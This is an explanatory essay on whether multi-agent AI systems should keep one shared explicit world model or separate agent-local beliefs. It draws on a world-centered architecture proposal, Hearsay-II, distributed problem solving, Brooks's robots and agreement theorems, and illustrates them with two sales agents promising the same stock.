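# Shared World Models and Agent-Local Beliefs in Multi-Agent AI Systems

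## What it means for agents to share a world model or keep their own

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that work on one task or act in one environment. Two household robots may tidy the same flat, or four coding assistants may change the same program. Each agent needs some picture of what is there, what condition it is in, and what would happen if the agent took a given action. The system's builders can let each agent form its own picture, or set up one explicit picture that all the agents read from and write to. That choice affects much of what goes wrong between agents and much of what an engineer can find out afterwards.

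### Agents, contexts and harnesses

Most such agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The function has no memory, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the model can take its first answer into account only if the new prompt includes that answer. The text a model reads on one call is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

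An LLM agent is a language model in a loop. The model reads its context and chooses an action, often a call to a tool such as a search engine or a database. Ordinary code, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads again. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's functions include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and where to store state.

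An agent's memory of its task is therefore whatever its harness keeps and feeds back to it. In the simplest case, the harness appends every action and result to a history and cuts the history when it no longer fits the context window. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines its agents this way.

### World models and beliefs

"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and predictors of physical dynamics. It broadly defines a world model as a learned representation of some part of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. For a team of agents, the model doesn't have to be learned. A neural network that predicts what a push will do to a cup is a world model,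 and so is a table of products with rules about who may change the quantities, because each represents what exists, what state it is in and how actions change it.

Agents rarely see their whole world. The standard mathematical model of this condition, called partial observability, is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Zhu also describes. At time t the world is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which depends on the state but may reveal only part of it, and takes an action aₜ. The next state, sₜ₊₁, depends on sₜ and aₜ, usually with some randomness. Because the agent never has direct access to sₜ, it must choose its actions based on its history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

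*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) treats an agent's memory as its belief state, a summary of the agent's history that stands in for the true state. A belief here is something an agent takes to be true when it acts, even if it is false. Using the word implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. Each agent has its own history and therefore its own set of beliefs.

An agent's beliefs can be stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), a prompt, a database or the harness code. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) lists seven parts of an agent's world model and the explicit form each could take. Facts about the world, now mostly implicit in the weights, could go into a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them. The effects of tools, which designers now describe in prose, could be written in a formal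 planning language. The goal, which agents now reconstruct at each call, could become a maintained specification. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle object that people find the scattered, implicit version hard to inspect and update.

A context falls somewhere in between. It is text that anyone can read, but reading it does not show how the model interpreted it. Upreti and colleagues observe that when a tool result contradicts earlier context, LLM agents can paraphrase the result so that the two appear to agree.

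### Two sales agents and a stock record

Suppose a company's stock record shows 10 units of a product, and two sales agents are serving two customers at once. Each agent reads the record, finds 10, and promises its customer 7, so the company has promised 14 units.

Both agents read the record correctly and at first held the same belief. After the first agent made its promise, it believed 3 units were free, while the second still believed 10 were. Such a difference between two agents' beliefs about the same thing is called divergence.

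If each agent now updates the record by subtracting its own 7 from the 10 it read, each writes 3. Both agents then believe 3, the record shows 3, and the divergence is gone. But the order book lists two orders of 7, which contradicts the record, so the company's records are inconsistent even though its agents agree.

Even a lone agent can be inaccurate. Suppose the shelf holds 6 items, but every copy of the record shows 10, and both agents read it and believe it. Then even a single promise of 7 will fail. Beliefs or records are consistent when they agree with each other and accurate when they match the actual state of the world. Agents can reach consistency by comparing them, but accuracy requires someone to check the shelf.

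Stock records are often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found errors in 65% of them. ECR Retail Loss' *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%* reports about the same share for more than 24,000 products in 11 British grocery stores. In those grocery stores, the records that overstated stock did so by a median of 4 units.

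Research on human teams makes the same distinction. Psychologists say that team members have a shared mental model when they hold compatible pictures of their task and of one another. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) studied the similarity and accuracy of those pictures as separate properties in 71 teams. Similarity and accuracy also require different evidence. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz sort the mismatches in team dialogue into contradictions, omissions, false beliefs and unsupported beliefs. The second sales agent's ignorance of the first promise is an omission, which an observer can find by comparing the two agents' beliefs. That comparison would not reveal that the belief in 10 units is false.

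### Sharing a world and sharing a model

Agents can act in the same world without sharing a model of it. In Kim and colleagues' formal definition, a system has one environment E, common to all its agents, while each agent has its own internal memory Mᵢ. For example, suppose two coding agents work in one repository, the common store of a program's files. If one renames a function, the file changes for both, but the other's context still holds the old name until its harness fetches the file again. The repository can serve as a shared model for some questions, such as which lines a file contains, because everyone can inspect its text. However, it does not contain what each agent plans to change next unless somebody writes that down.

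The stock record also blurs the distinction, because it both describes the shelf and holds reservations. It can be wrong about what is on the shelf, but a reservation exists because somebody entered it, so for reservations the record is close to being the fact itself. The same is true of bookings and approvals. This is one reason to expect a shared model to work better in an office, where more of the facts are of this kind, than in a kitchen.

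A shared model gives agents a common reference for their beliefs, but each agent still has beliefs of its own. The language model can use only what is in its context, so the harness must copy the relevant part of the shared model into it, and that copy can be out of date a moment later. Upreti and colleagues describe the same cycle inside a single agent, which loads a working copy of its world model at the start of each step and writes the revised version back at the end.

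### The range of designs

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that frameworks for agent memory leave basic access rules unspecified: whether one agent may read another's long-term memory, whether it may also write there, and whether the unit of access is a document or a single record. Designs differ most clearly in where the state is stored, who may change it and who resolves conflicts.

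| Design | Where the state lives | Who may change it | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private beliefs, no messages | Each agent's context | The agent and its harness | Nobody, until outputs meet or an action fails |
| Private beliefs with messages | Each agent's context | The agent and its harness, partly in response to messages | The agents, by discussion |
| Private but explicit beliefs | One inspectable record per agent | The owner's harness | The agents, or a merge rule if the designers wrote one |
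| Shared log or blackboard | One common store of entries | Any agent, by posting | Each reader, or a control program |
| Shared typed model with write rules | One common store with declared types and operations | Agents with permission, through those operations | The rules |
| Central planner | The planner's own context or store | The planner | The planner |

Agents at the private end exchange nothing. Kim and colleagues include such a design, called "Independent", in which each agent works alone and a final step joins the outputs without comparing them. Two sales agents working this way would deliver both promises.

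If the agents can exchange messages, the first can tell the second that it has just promised 7. Each agent still keeps its own copy of the state in its context, so the message prevents the second promise only if it arrives in time and the second agent takes it into account. In the version that Kim and colleagues call decentralized, every agent can message every other, and the agents debate for several rounds to try to reach a consensus.

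Private beliefs can also be explicit. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave each of two simulated household robots its own world graph, a tree running from house to room to furniture to object that fills in as the robot explores. For analysis, they distinguish what a robot has seen from a larger set that also includes whatever its partner has mentioned. An experimenter can then compute how much the two robots' pictures of the house overlap instead of guessing from their behaviour.

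*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) moves this design partway toward sharing. Each agent updates its own graph from what it sees, and in one condition a synchronization step then sets every object that either agent knows about to its true position and state in both graphs. The paper argues that this step adds no information beyond what the two agents already held between them, because only the agents move objects and each records what it has moved. That would not hold in a shop, where customers, thieves and breakages also change what is on the shelf. The agents could pool everything they know and still record 10 items when the shelf holds 6.

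A shared log or blackboard keeps state in a common workspace instead of in the individual agents. Blackboard systems are older than language models. In Hearsay-II, an early speech recognizer, specialist programs posted partial solutions to a common memory while a control component chose which specialist ran next. A publish-subscribe pool is a looser arrangement in which agents post messages and receive those on topics they follow. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such a pool as untyped shared state. Untyped means that the pool stores "promised 7 to customer A" as text, with no link to the stock figure it affects. If a second promise exceeded the remaining stock, both promises would appear in the pool and any reader could spot the conflict, but the pool would not prevent it.

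In a shared typed model, each entry has a declared type and can change only through declared operations. A sales agent cannot overwrite a stock count of 10 with 3. It must call an operation such as "reserve 7", which checks that enough stock is free and subtracts the amount in one step. If two such calls arrive, the first succeeds and leaves 3, so the second fails. Because the rules resolve the conflict, the result depends heavily on whether whoever wrote the rules foresaw it. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, 2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which state changes only through methods that the model declares.

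The limiting case is a central planner, which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe as a single coordinator with access to every agent's observations. Such a planner would have no reason to promise 14 units, but it would still promise 7 from a shelf of 6 if no agent had counted them, because it has only what the agents have observed. The orchestrator in many LLM systems, an agent that hands out subtasks and collects the results, has less access than this. Kim and colleagues point out that a multi-agent system has to compress its global context into messages between agents, so an orchestrator plans largely from summaries.

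Yu and colleagues judge that most actual systems mix these designs, combining local working memory with selectively shared artifacts. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes one such hybrid, in which each agent keeps a record of its own experiences and all agents draw on a common store of procedures.

### Three claims about shared models

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina recommend the shared model for structured, rule-governed domains such as enterprises, finance and healthcare, but advise against it for robots in unknown spaces. Their case for using it in those structured domains rests on three claims.

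1. Local models diverge. Agents that keep separate pictures come to hold different beliefs about the same things. One promise is enough to produce this in the stock example. How often it happens to agents that can talk to each other, and how much damage it does, are empirical matters.

2. A shared model restores consistency. Yu and colleagues give a reason for caution, since agents with a common store can still overwrite one another or read old values unless something coordinates them. A fair test has to separate the effect of the common store from the effect of the rules for writing to it. The claim also concerns agreement, which is less than truth. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point about shared definitions: they need links to observations, timestamps and provenance (the recorded origin of an entry), because consistent meanings do not guarantee correct facts.

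3. A shared model makes behaviour traceable and verifiable. Traceability is the ability to follow a belief or action back to what produced it, for instance from a promise of 7 to the reading of 10 and on to whoever entered the 10. Verifiability is the ability to check a belief, update or action against a stated rule or against the world. A system can have one without the other. A complete log of both promises would let an engineer trace the blunder even if no rule existed to flag it, and a rule against overselling could block the second promise and leave no trace of why the agent attempted it. The choice of yardstick matters as well: a promise of 7 passes a check against a record of 10 and fails a check against a shelf of 6.

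## The proposal to build agent systems around one explicit world model

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, of Irkutsk State University, call the usual way of building multi-agent systems agent-centered because each agent keeps its own picture of the environment and reasons and learns from it. They propose a world-centered architecture instead, in which the agents are subordinate to one explicit model of the world. Agents read the model to find out the current state of the world and act by changing the model. The system also stores what it learns in the model rather than in any one agent. AI researchers built systems around a shared store as early as the 1970s, and one of them later argued strongly for local views.

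### What the model contains

In the proposal, "world" means the entities, relations, states and norms that agents have to reason about and coordinate over, not the physical environment. A company's world therefore includes its contracts and approval rules. The proposal formally defines a world as a tuple, W = (E, R, S, A, T, C). The two sales agents and their stock record illustrate each part.

| Part | Meaning | In the stock example |
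|---|---|---|
| E | Entities | Products, customers, reservations |
| R | Relations among entities | This reservation is for that customer and that product |
| S | Possible states | The units on record and the reservations in force |
| A | Admissible actions | Reserve, release, receive a delivery, enter a count |
| T: S × A → S | Transitions | Reserving 7 when 10 are free leaves 3 free |
| C | Constraints on states and transitions | Reservations may not exceed the units on record |

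T can also be a relation instead of a function, which allows one action to have several possible outcomes.

Unlike the standard model of partial observability, the tuple has no observations, so it does not distinguish the state S from what an agent perceives of it. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina mention informally that a world specifies which knowledge is shared and which is private, but no part of the tuple represents what a given agent believes. The formalism therefore cannot express two agents holding different beliefs about the same state, which is the problem the architecture is meant to solve. It also cannot express a record that lists 10 units when the shelf holds 6, unless the designers add the shelf as a separate entity.

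### Which worlds qualify

The paper says the design suits only some worlds. It classifies worlds by six dimensions and considers the first, ontological explicitness, the most critical.

| Dimension | Favourable to a shared model | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological explicitness | People can list what exists (a legal system, a game) | Agents must infer what exists from perception (a natural scene) |
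| Structural stability | Concepts change slowly and on purpose (regulation) | Objects and relations come and go unpredictably (exploration) |
| Normativity | Explicit rules govern actions (finance) | Physics or chance governs events |
| Observability | Agents can inspect and share the state (a database) | Agents must infer the state (a physical environment) |
| Semantic ambition | New cases fit known concepts (accounting) | Fundamentally new kinds of thing appear |
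| Perception or deliberation | The hard part is reasoning and coordination | The hard part is sensing and interpretation |

The proposal sorts worlds into five types by how well they suit an explicit shared model. Institutions such as enterprises, governments, financial systems and healthcare organizations are ideal because they are favourable on every dimension. Games and simulated economies are highly suitable, though usually simpler. Smart factories and traffic systems are partially suitable because a shared model can coordinate them from a layer above the subsystems that depend on perception. Self-driving cars on open roads and robots in unknown spaces are poorly suited. Creative and exploratory domains without a settled ontology are unsuitable until some stable structure emerges.

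The conditions of applicability restate the favourable column. A world-centered architecture is appropriate when:

1. the world has an explicit ontology, or people can construct one;
2. that ontology is stable;
3. explicit norms or protocols govern actions;
4. agents can represent and share the world's state;
5. new concepts arrive only within bounds;
6. deliberation outweighs perception.

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina present this list as a definition and derive it from argument, not from cases where the design worked or failed. They give no scale for any dimension and no threshold, so someone whose domain is only partly suitable has to rely on their own judgment.

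The classification by sector is also too coarse. A hospital's appointments, prescriptions and bills are institutional facts, but a patient's illness is a hidden state that doctors infer from tests. Retailers' stock records are often wrong, even though a retailer looks like a typical enterprise. In both organizations, only some facts meet the fourth condition. The conditions make more sense when a designer applies them to one kind of fact at a time.

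### Facts, learned regularities and declared methods

The architecture implements a world as a semantic model with two layers. The lower layer is an object ontology, which holds the current facts and declares the only methods that can change them. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025), which Mantsivoda wrote with Vityaev, gives Age(Ann) = 15 as an example of a fact. The stock record would contain Units(product) = 10 in the same form. This layer also enforces the domain's constraints, gives the agents a common context and supplies the data for learning.

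The upper layer holds regularities that a learning program finds in the facts in the layer below. Each gives the probability of an outcome under certain conditions, such as a 0.8 probability that a December order from a certain supplier arrives late. *Don't Forget Imagination!* restricts the search to relations with a high conditional probability and no superfluous conditions. If adding "and the order was for more than 50 units" does not improve the prediction, the learner should leave it out. The paper calls these relations causal, but a high conditional probability in past records is not enough to establish a cause. An agent that moves its orders to November because of such a relation may get deliveries that are just as late.

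A system built this way runs in a loop. A transaction changes the facts, the learning program updates the regularities affected by the change, the agents read both layers, and an agent calls a declared method, which starts another transaction. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina acknowledge that the search for regularities can grow combinatorially. To limit this growth, they propose that the designers select in advance the terms the learner may use for each task. They also concede that learning lags behind events, which makes the architecture better suited to management and analysis than to high-frequency control.

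An LLM agent typically gets a snapshot of the part of the world model that its role permits, a list of the methods it may call, and relevant regularities translated into ordinary language. A well-designed semantic model can also generate its own server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools and data to language models. The paper predicts that this grounding will reduce hallucination, loss of context and unverifiable reasoning, but does not test the prediction.

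### The two sales agents under this architecture

Suppose the designers declare a method reserve(product, customer, n) and a constraint that reservations must not exceed the units on record. Both sales agents receive a snapshot showing 10 units free, and each decides to promise 7.

The first agent's call succeeds and leaves 3 units free. The second agent still has the old snapshot in its context, so it also calls the method with n = 7, and the method rejects the call. The second agent then reads a new snapshot and offers its customer 3 units, or 7 later.

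This result depends on the platform carrying out each check and the change that follows it as one unit. If both calls could read 10 before either reserved anything, both would succeed. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina assign "transactional correctness" to the lower layer without describing the mechanism, but ordinary databases have provided such mechanisms for decades.

The agents' beliefs still diverged between the two calls, but the architecture prevented a second reservation based on the outdated belief. This benefit is narrower than keeping the agents' beliefs in agreement, and it is the one that matters to this company.

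The protection covers only the model. If the second agent writes "Your 7 units are confirmed" to its customer before calling the method, the records stay consistent, but they don't include the promise made to the customer. The designers would also have to make the confirmation part of a declared method, so that the message goes out only after the reservation succeeds.

The check also misses the error if the shelf holds only 6 items, so the first reservation passes and the delivery fails. The learning layer could help a little. If employees regularly enter counts, it might learn that records more than two months old tend to overstate stock. An agent could then ask for a recount before making a large promise, but a person would still have to count the items on the shelf.

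### The evidence from Ontobox

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina have implemented the architecture in a platform named Ontobox, formerly bSystem. They list three applications: a management system for a private clinic, a system for car loans, and automatic control of hydroponic farms. They conclude that the implementation "confirmed the practical viability" of the architecture for large-scale applications.

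They give no figures for the number of agents, users or transactions in these systems, or for errors, costs or response times. They also don't compare the systems with an agent-centered design on the same task. They call the platform "an existence proof", which is about right. It shows that people can build systems of this kind, but not that separate agents would have diverged in the clinic or that the shared model reduced anyone's mistakes.

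The farms would have been the most interesting case to measure because their pumps, plants and sensors look more like the paper's partially suitable cyber-physical type than its ideal type. Results from a farm could have indicated how well the approach works outside the ideal type.

Developers have to write the semantic model and choose the learner's vocabulary at the start, and both tasks take considerable domain expertise. The finished model then serves as an executable specification, and the platform produces the working system from it. This greatly raises developers' productivity, according to the paper, which again gives no figure.

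### Hearsay-II and the first blackboard

Hearsay-II, a speech recognizer from Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known early system in which independent programs worked together through a shared data store. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, 1980).

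Its specialist programs, the knowledge sources, never called one another. One generated possible syllables from segments of sound, another generated possible words from syllables, and another tested whether a string of words formed a grammatical phrase. Each had a condition and an action. When an entry on the blackboard met the condition, the action became eligible to run, and the entries it added could trigger other programs. Every entry had a position in time, a credibility rating, and links to the entries that supported it. A scheduler ran whichever waiting action it estimated to be most promising.

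These entries were hypotheses, and many contradicted each other. The sound might fit "tell" or "till", and a moment later "rings" or "brings", so the blackboard could hold four versions of the same phrase at once. The system needed these alternatives because its first pass, which identified words from the sound alone, found only about 75% of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 wrong competitors. If the blackboard had accepted only one word per slot at that stage, later programs would have had little chance to repair the sentence. In the ontology of a world-centered system, by contrast, Units(product) has one value, and probabilities describe general regularities, not rival accounts of the current state.

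On 23 new test sentences, Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% and got at least one word wrong in 19%. Its accuracy depended on scheduling as well as the common store. In a separate experiment, Erman and colleagues compared the selective scheduler with a version that ran every eligible program in each round. The selective scheduler cut the share of sentences with a wrong word from 48% to 29% and took less than half the processing time. Both versions had the same blackboard, so the difference came from choosing which programs to run and when.

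Harpy, a rival system from the same university, used a single network of about 15,000 nodes compiled from grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. A simple program searched the network for the path closest to the sound. On the same task, Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and it ran faster. Erman and colleagues attributed this to Harpy's broader search, better rules for how adjacent words run together, and more extensive tuning. They thought its structure was excellent for a tightly constrained language but expected problems on tasks that needed more varied knowledge. This gives some support to the view that one integrated model works better in closed, well-specified domains, although Harpy had a single search program and no agents to coordinate.

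The blackboard also had a limit that bears on how much agents should share. Most knowledge sources shared their results but kept private data structures for their internal work. The word recognizer had its own networks, and the program that assembled word sequences used a large table of which words could follow which. When the developers tried to run these internal steps through the blackboard, the attempts either failed or slowed the system intolerably. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina allow for the same division, since they require changes of state to go through the model but not every step of an agent's reasoning. Designers of LLM systems have since revived the blackboard.

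### Usable answers from inconsistent views

Victor Lesser, who helped build Hearsay-II, later studied systems without a single blackboard. In 1983, Lesser and Corkill's *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* considered a network of computers, or nodes, that track vehicles by sound. Each node has sensors that cover one area. A sensor can miss a vehicle, report one that isn't there, or give the wrong location. The nodes could correct many of these errors by pooling all their raw data, but Lesser and Corkill judged that this would require too much communication to be feasible.

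Their alternative was a "functionally accurate, cooperative" system. Each node forms tentative conclusions from its own data and sends only those conclusions to the other nodes, which use them to revise theirs. These conclusions may be incomplete, wrong or inconsistent with each other, but the system is functionally accurate if its final answer is good enough.

The first test used three complete copies of Hearsay-II. Each copy processed one segment of a spoken sentence, and the copies exchanged only phrases they had tentatively recognized. The network performed well, and its performance declined gradually even when up to half of the messages were lost. Lesser and Corkill also saw two kinds of wasted effort. A node that had found a good solution could not switch to a new problem and kept producing worse solutions. And a node with noisy data often reached a wrong conclusion quickly and sent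 it out, which distracted the nodes with better data and delayed the right answer considerably.

The encouraging results in the 1983 article came from three nodes working on a speech task, which was a narrow basis for general conclusions. Lesser and Corkill built the vehicle testbed to find out how far those results would generalize. It simulated a network of Hearsay-II nodes and let experimenters vary the sensor errors, the skill of each program and the lines of authority. They could also set a node to discount messages from a particular sender. A hidden store held the correct interpretation, so experimenters could measure how far each node was from it while the node worked. They could also give all the data to one node and use its performance as a benchmark for the distributed versions.

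*A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) works through an example in which two agents track aircraft across neighbouring regions. Agent A has good data on a real aircraft at times 1 to 3. Its sensor then misses the aircraft and picks up reflected sound, a "ghost", at times 4 to 7. A's most credible interpretation is therefore one long ghost track, and the aircraft disappears from its map. Agent B has tracked the same aircraft from time 5 to time 10, but over too few points to be confident. When B sends its partial track, A sees that its own first three points lead into it. A infers that its sensor missed the aircraft in between, and now labels only its later points as a ghost. The combined track includes a position at time 4 that neither sensor recorded.

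Both agents' maps contained errors, so adopting either one as the common model would have preserved an error. The agents reached the correct map by revising both. A central store holding all the raw data might also have produced it. Lesser argues against such a store because it requires too much communication and causes too much delay. He adds that faster networks remove only part of this overhead, because the sender still has to select and package information and the receiver has to fit it into what it already has. LLM agents face a similar overhead, since whatever one agent sends takes up room in another's context.

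Local views also have drawbacks. Lesser writes that each agent must maintain competing interpretations, judge how far to trust partial results, and revisit earlier decisions when new information arrives. Such an agent is generally more complex and takes more resources to run than one that works alone. Agents can also duplicate work or sit idle unless something coordinates them.

Much of the approach's success depends on vehicle identification being commutative, a property that Lesser and Corkill state explicitly. An action that is possible now remains possible later, and the order of actions does not affect the result. A wrong guess therefore never rules out the right answer, although it can waste time that the network needs. Promising stock lacks this property. Once one customer has reserved 7 of the 10 units, a second reservation of 7 is no longer possible, so the first customer to reserve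 gets the goods. Two sales agents who exchange tentative views and agree a minute later may already have promised the same stock to both customers.

This distinction does not follow the division between institutions and the physical world, because one institution can do both kinds of work. At an insurance company, investigators deciding whether five claims come from one fraud ring weigh competing hypotheses that they can easily withdraw, much as in aircraft tracking. Paying the claims is harder to undo, so it calls for a checked operation on a common record.

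### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had a more radical objection, which applies to private models as much as shared ones. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. In Brooks's view, a robot should therefore sense the world "appropriately and often enough" instead of maintaining a symbolic description of it.

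His robot Herbert wandered through offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. Its behaviour-generating modules sent each other no messages. A laser-based module found a can and turned the robot until its arm lined up with the can. The arm modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to reach. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. No module held expectations about what would happen next, so there were no outdated expectations to correct.

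Brooks also doubts that one description can serve every purpose. In a classic AI puzzle about a monkey and some bananas, the description mentions boxes, bananas and what is above what, so it is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Any common ontology has this problem. For example, a sales department and an auditor may need different facts about the same order, and the designers have to anticipate both.

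Another of Brooks's robots, Toto, is relevant to the claim that consistency requires a shared model, because it built a globally consistent map without storing it centrally. Each landmark it found became a small, separate process linked to its neighbours, and together these processes formed the map Toto used to navigate.

Brooks's evidence for these claims is that his robots worked. He gives no measured comparison with a centrally modelled robot on the same task, and he lists as unsolved how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to combine several sources of perception when a task requires it. His evidence against a shared model is therefore about as informal as the Ontobox evidence for one, though he describes his machines' behaviour in far more detail.

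In the stock example, Brooks would advise an agent to look at the shelf before promising anything. That fixes the problem of the inaccurate record, because an agent that sees 6 units will not promise 7. It does not prevent the double promise when the shelf holds 10 units, because both agents see 10 and a promise does not change what is on the shelf. They could coordinate as Herbert's modules did only if the first agent physically moved its 7 units aside. Otherwise the reservation exists only in the company's records, and an agent can sense it only by reading them. For facts that exist only in records, Brooks's advice and the world-centered proposal recommend the same thing.

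### An answer by limitation

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina limit their own claim rather than try to rebut the case for local views, and they cite neither Brooks nor Lesser. They accept that agent-centered designs work well in perceptual and exploratory domains, exclude robots in unknown spaces, and consider traffic systems suitable only for a shared upper layer. Herbert's offices and Lesser's noisy microphones fall mostly outside this claim, so the successes of local views there do not contradict it.

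The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the claim less informative. A shared model is obviously feasible if agents can represent and share the state, the concepts are stable, and explicit rules govern every action. The paper gives no evidence on whether a shared model works better than the alternatives. Two sales agents with private views who message each other regularly might do almost as well with much less design effort.

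The proposal defines its scope by whole domains, including enterprises and excluding open-ended robotics. In the stock example, however, the boundary runs through a single record. The reservations meet all six conditions, but the number of items on the shelf fails the fourth because it can change without any call to a method. A designer following these conditions would treat the shared model as authoritative on who has reserved what, and would store the stock figure as an observation with the date of the last count.

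## Theory: why separately kept beliefs come apart

The case for a shared model starts from the claim that agents who keep separate beliefs come to disagree. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have described several ways this can happen, mostly with people or sensors in mind. Agents may see different evidence, interpret the same evidence differently, or count one piece of evidence twice. They may also all lack the deciding fact, or hold beliefs that agree pair by pair but cannot all be true together. A shared model is the right remedy for only some of these problems.

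### Different evidence

The two sales agents disagreed because only one of them knew about the first promise. The natural remedy is to have them talk, which must work under ideal conditions. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior for an event, and their posteriors for it are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

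Aumann describes what a person knows by dividing the possible states of the world into cells. The person learns only which cell contains the true state. For two people, Ada and Ben, let P be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and does not split any of their cells. A fact is common knowledge when it holds throughout P. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ada's posterior for an event is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Ada then has posterior q₁ in every one of her cells inside P, so the probability of the event given P is also q₁. The same reasoning with Ben's cells gives q₂. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

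Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states, here numbered 1 to 4. Ada can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The event is that the state is 1 or 4. If the true state is 1, Ada assigns the event a probability of 1/2 and Ben assigns it 1/3, and each can work out the other's posterior. They can still disagree because Ben cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Ada could not rule out state 4, where Ben would be certain of the event.

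If they announce their figures, they end up agreeing. Ben's "1/3" rules out state 4 for both of them. If the state were 3, Ada would now answer "0". She answers "1/2" instead, so Ben concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and changes his figure to 1/2 as well.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied exchanges of this kind, in which two agents repeatedly announce and revise their posteriors. If the agents have a common prior and finite information partitions, they always end with the same posterior. But this can take many rounds. For any n, there is an example in which each agent repeats its own posterior for n − 1 rounds, and the two agree only in round n. A harness that limits agents to a few rounds of debate could therefore stop an exchange just before the agents would have agreed.

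The posterior they agree on can also be worse than the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two results match. Whatever they roll, both answer 1/6, so they agree from the start and have nothing to revise. If they told each other their rolls, they would know for certain whether the results match. The same situation can easily arise in a company. If one agent holds a delivery note and another holds the invoice, neither can tell from its own document whether the two match, and exchanging confidence levels will not help.

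Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, agents who exchange posteriors once reach the posterior that their pooled evidence implies. If the dice are very slightly unfair, for example, each result gives a slightly different probability of a match, so announcing 17.0% instead of 16.8% reveals the roll. But the agents must announce exact figures, because "about 17%" reveals nothing about the roll. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, add that if an agent has observed several continuous quantities, one number will typically not reveal them all.

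A posterior also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Someone who then sees h heads in n tosses assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. One head in one toss gives 2/3, and so do three heads in four tosses. If Ada announces 2/3 and Ben announces 1/3, the pooled evidence could be one head and one tail, which gives 1/2. It could also be Ada's single head and Ben's one head and three tails, which gives 3/7. Aumann's result implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised figures, but they would agree sooner by reporting their tosses.

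Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and suggests that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Software agents may not meet the theorem's conditions either. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions plausibly come close to having a common prior, but agents built on different models may not. There is also no guarantee that any agent revises its beliefs by the rules of probability.

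### Different models of the same evidence

Suppose two agents want to know whether a delivery has arrived. Each starts at 0.5, and each reads the same three reports from a warehouse scanner, all "yes". Agent A believes that the scanner is right 80% of the time, agent B believes that it is right 40% of the time, and both treat the reports as independent. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the delivery has arrived by the probability of a "yes" if it has, divided by the probability of a "yes" if it has not:

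- A: odds of (0.8/0.2)³ = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985.
- B: odds of (0.4/0.6)³ = 8 to 27, a probability of 8/35, or about 0.23.

Both agents have calculated correctly from the same evidence. Aumann's theorem does not apply, because their priors about the scanner differ. More reports of the same kind push their probabilities further apart. After ten, A's is above 0.99999 and B's is below 0.02.

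If agents know how often a source is right, each can learn the truth from enough reports, however wrong its starting opinion, so their beliefs should converge. But they may continue to disagree if they are also unsure how reliable the source is. Suppose a scanner reports "yes" 80% of the time. The delivery may have arrived and the scanner may be right 80% of the time, or the delivery may not have arrived and the scanner may be right only 20% of the time. The agents cannot tell from the reports alone which is true.

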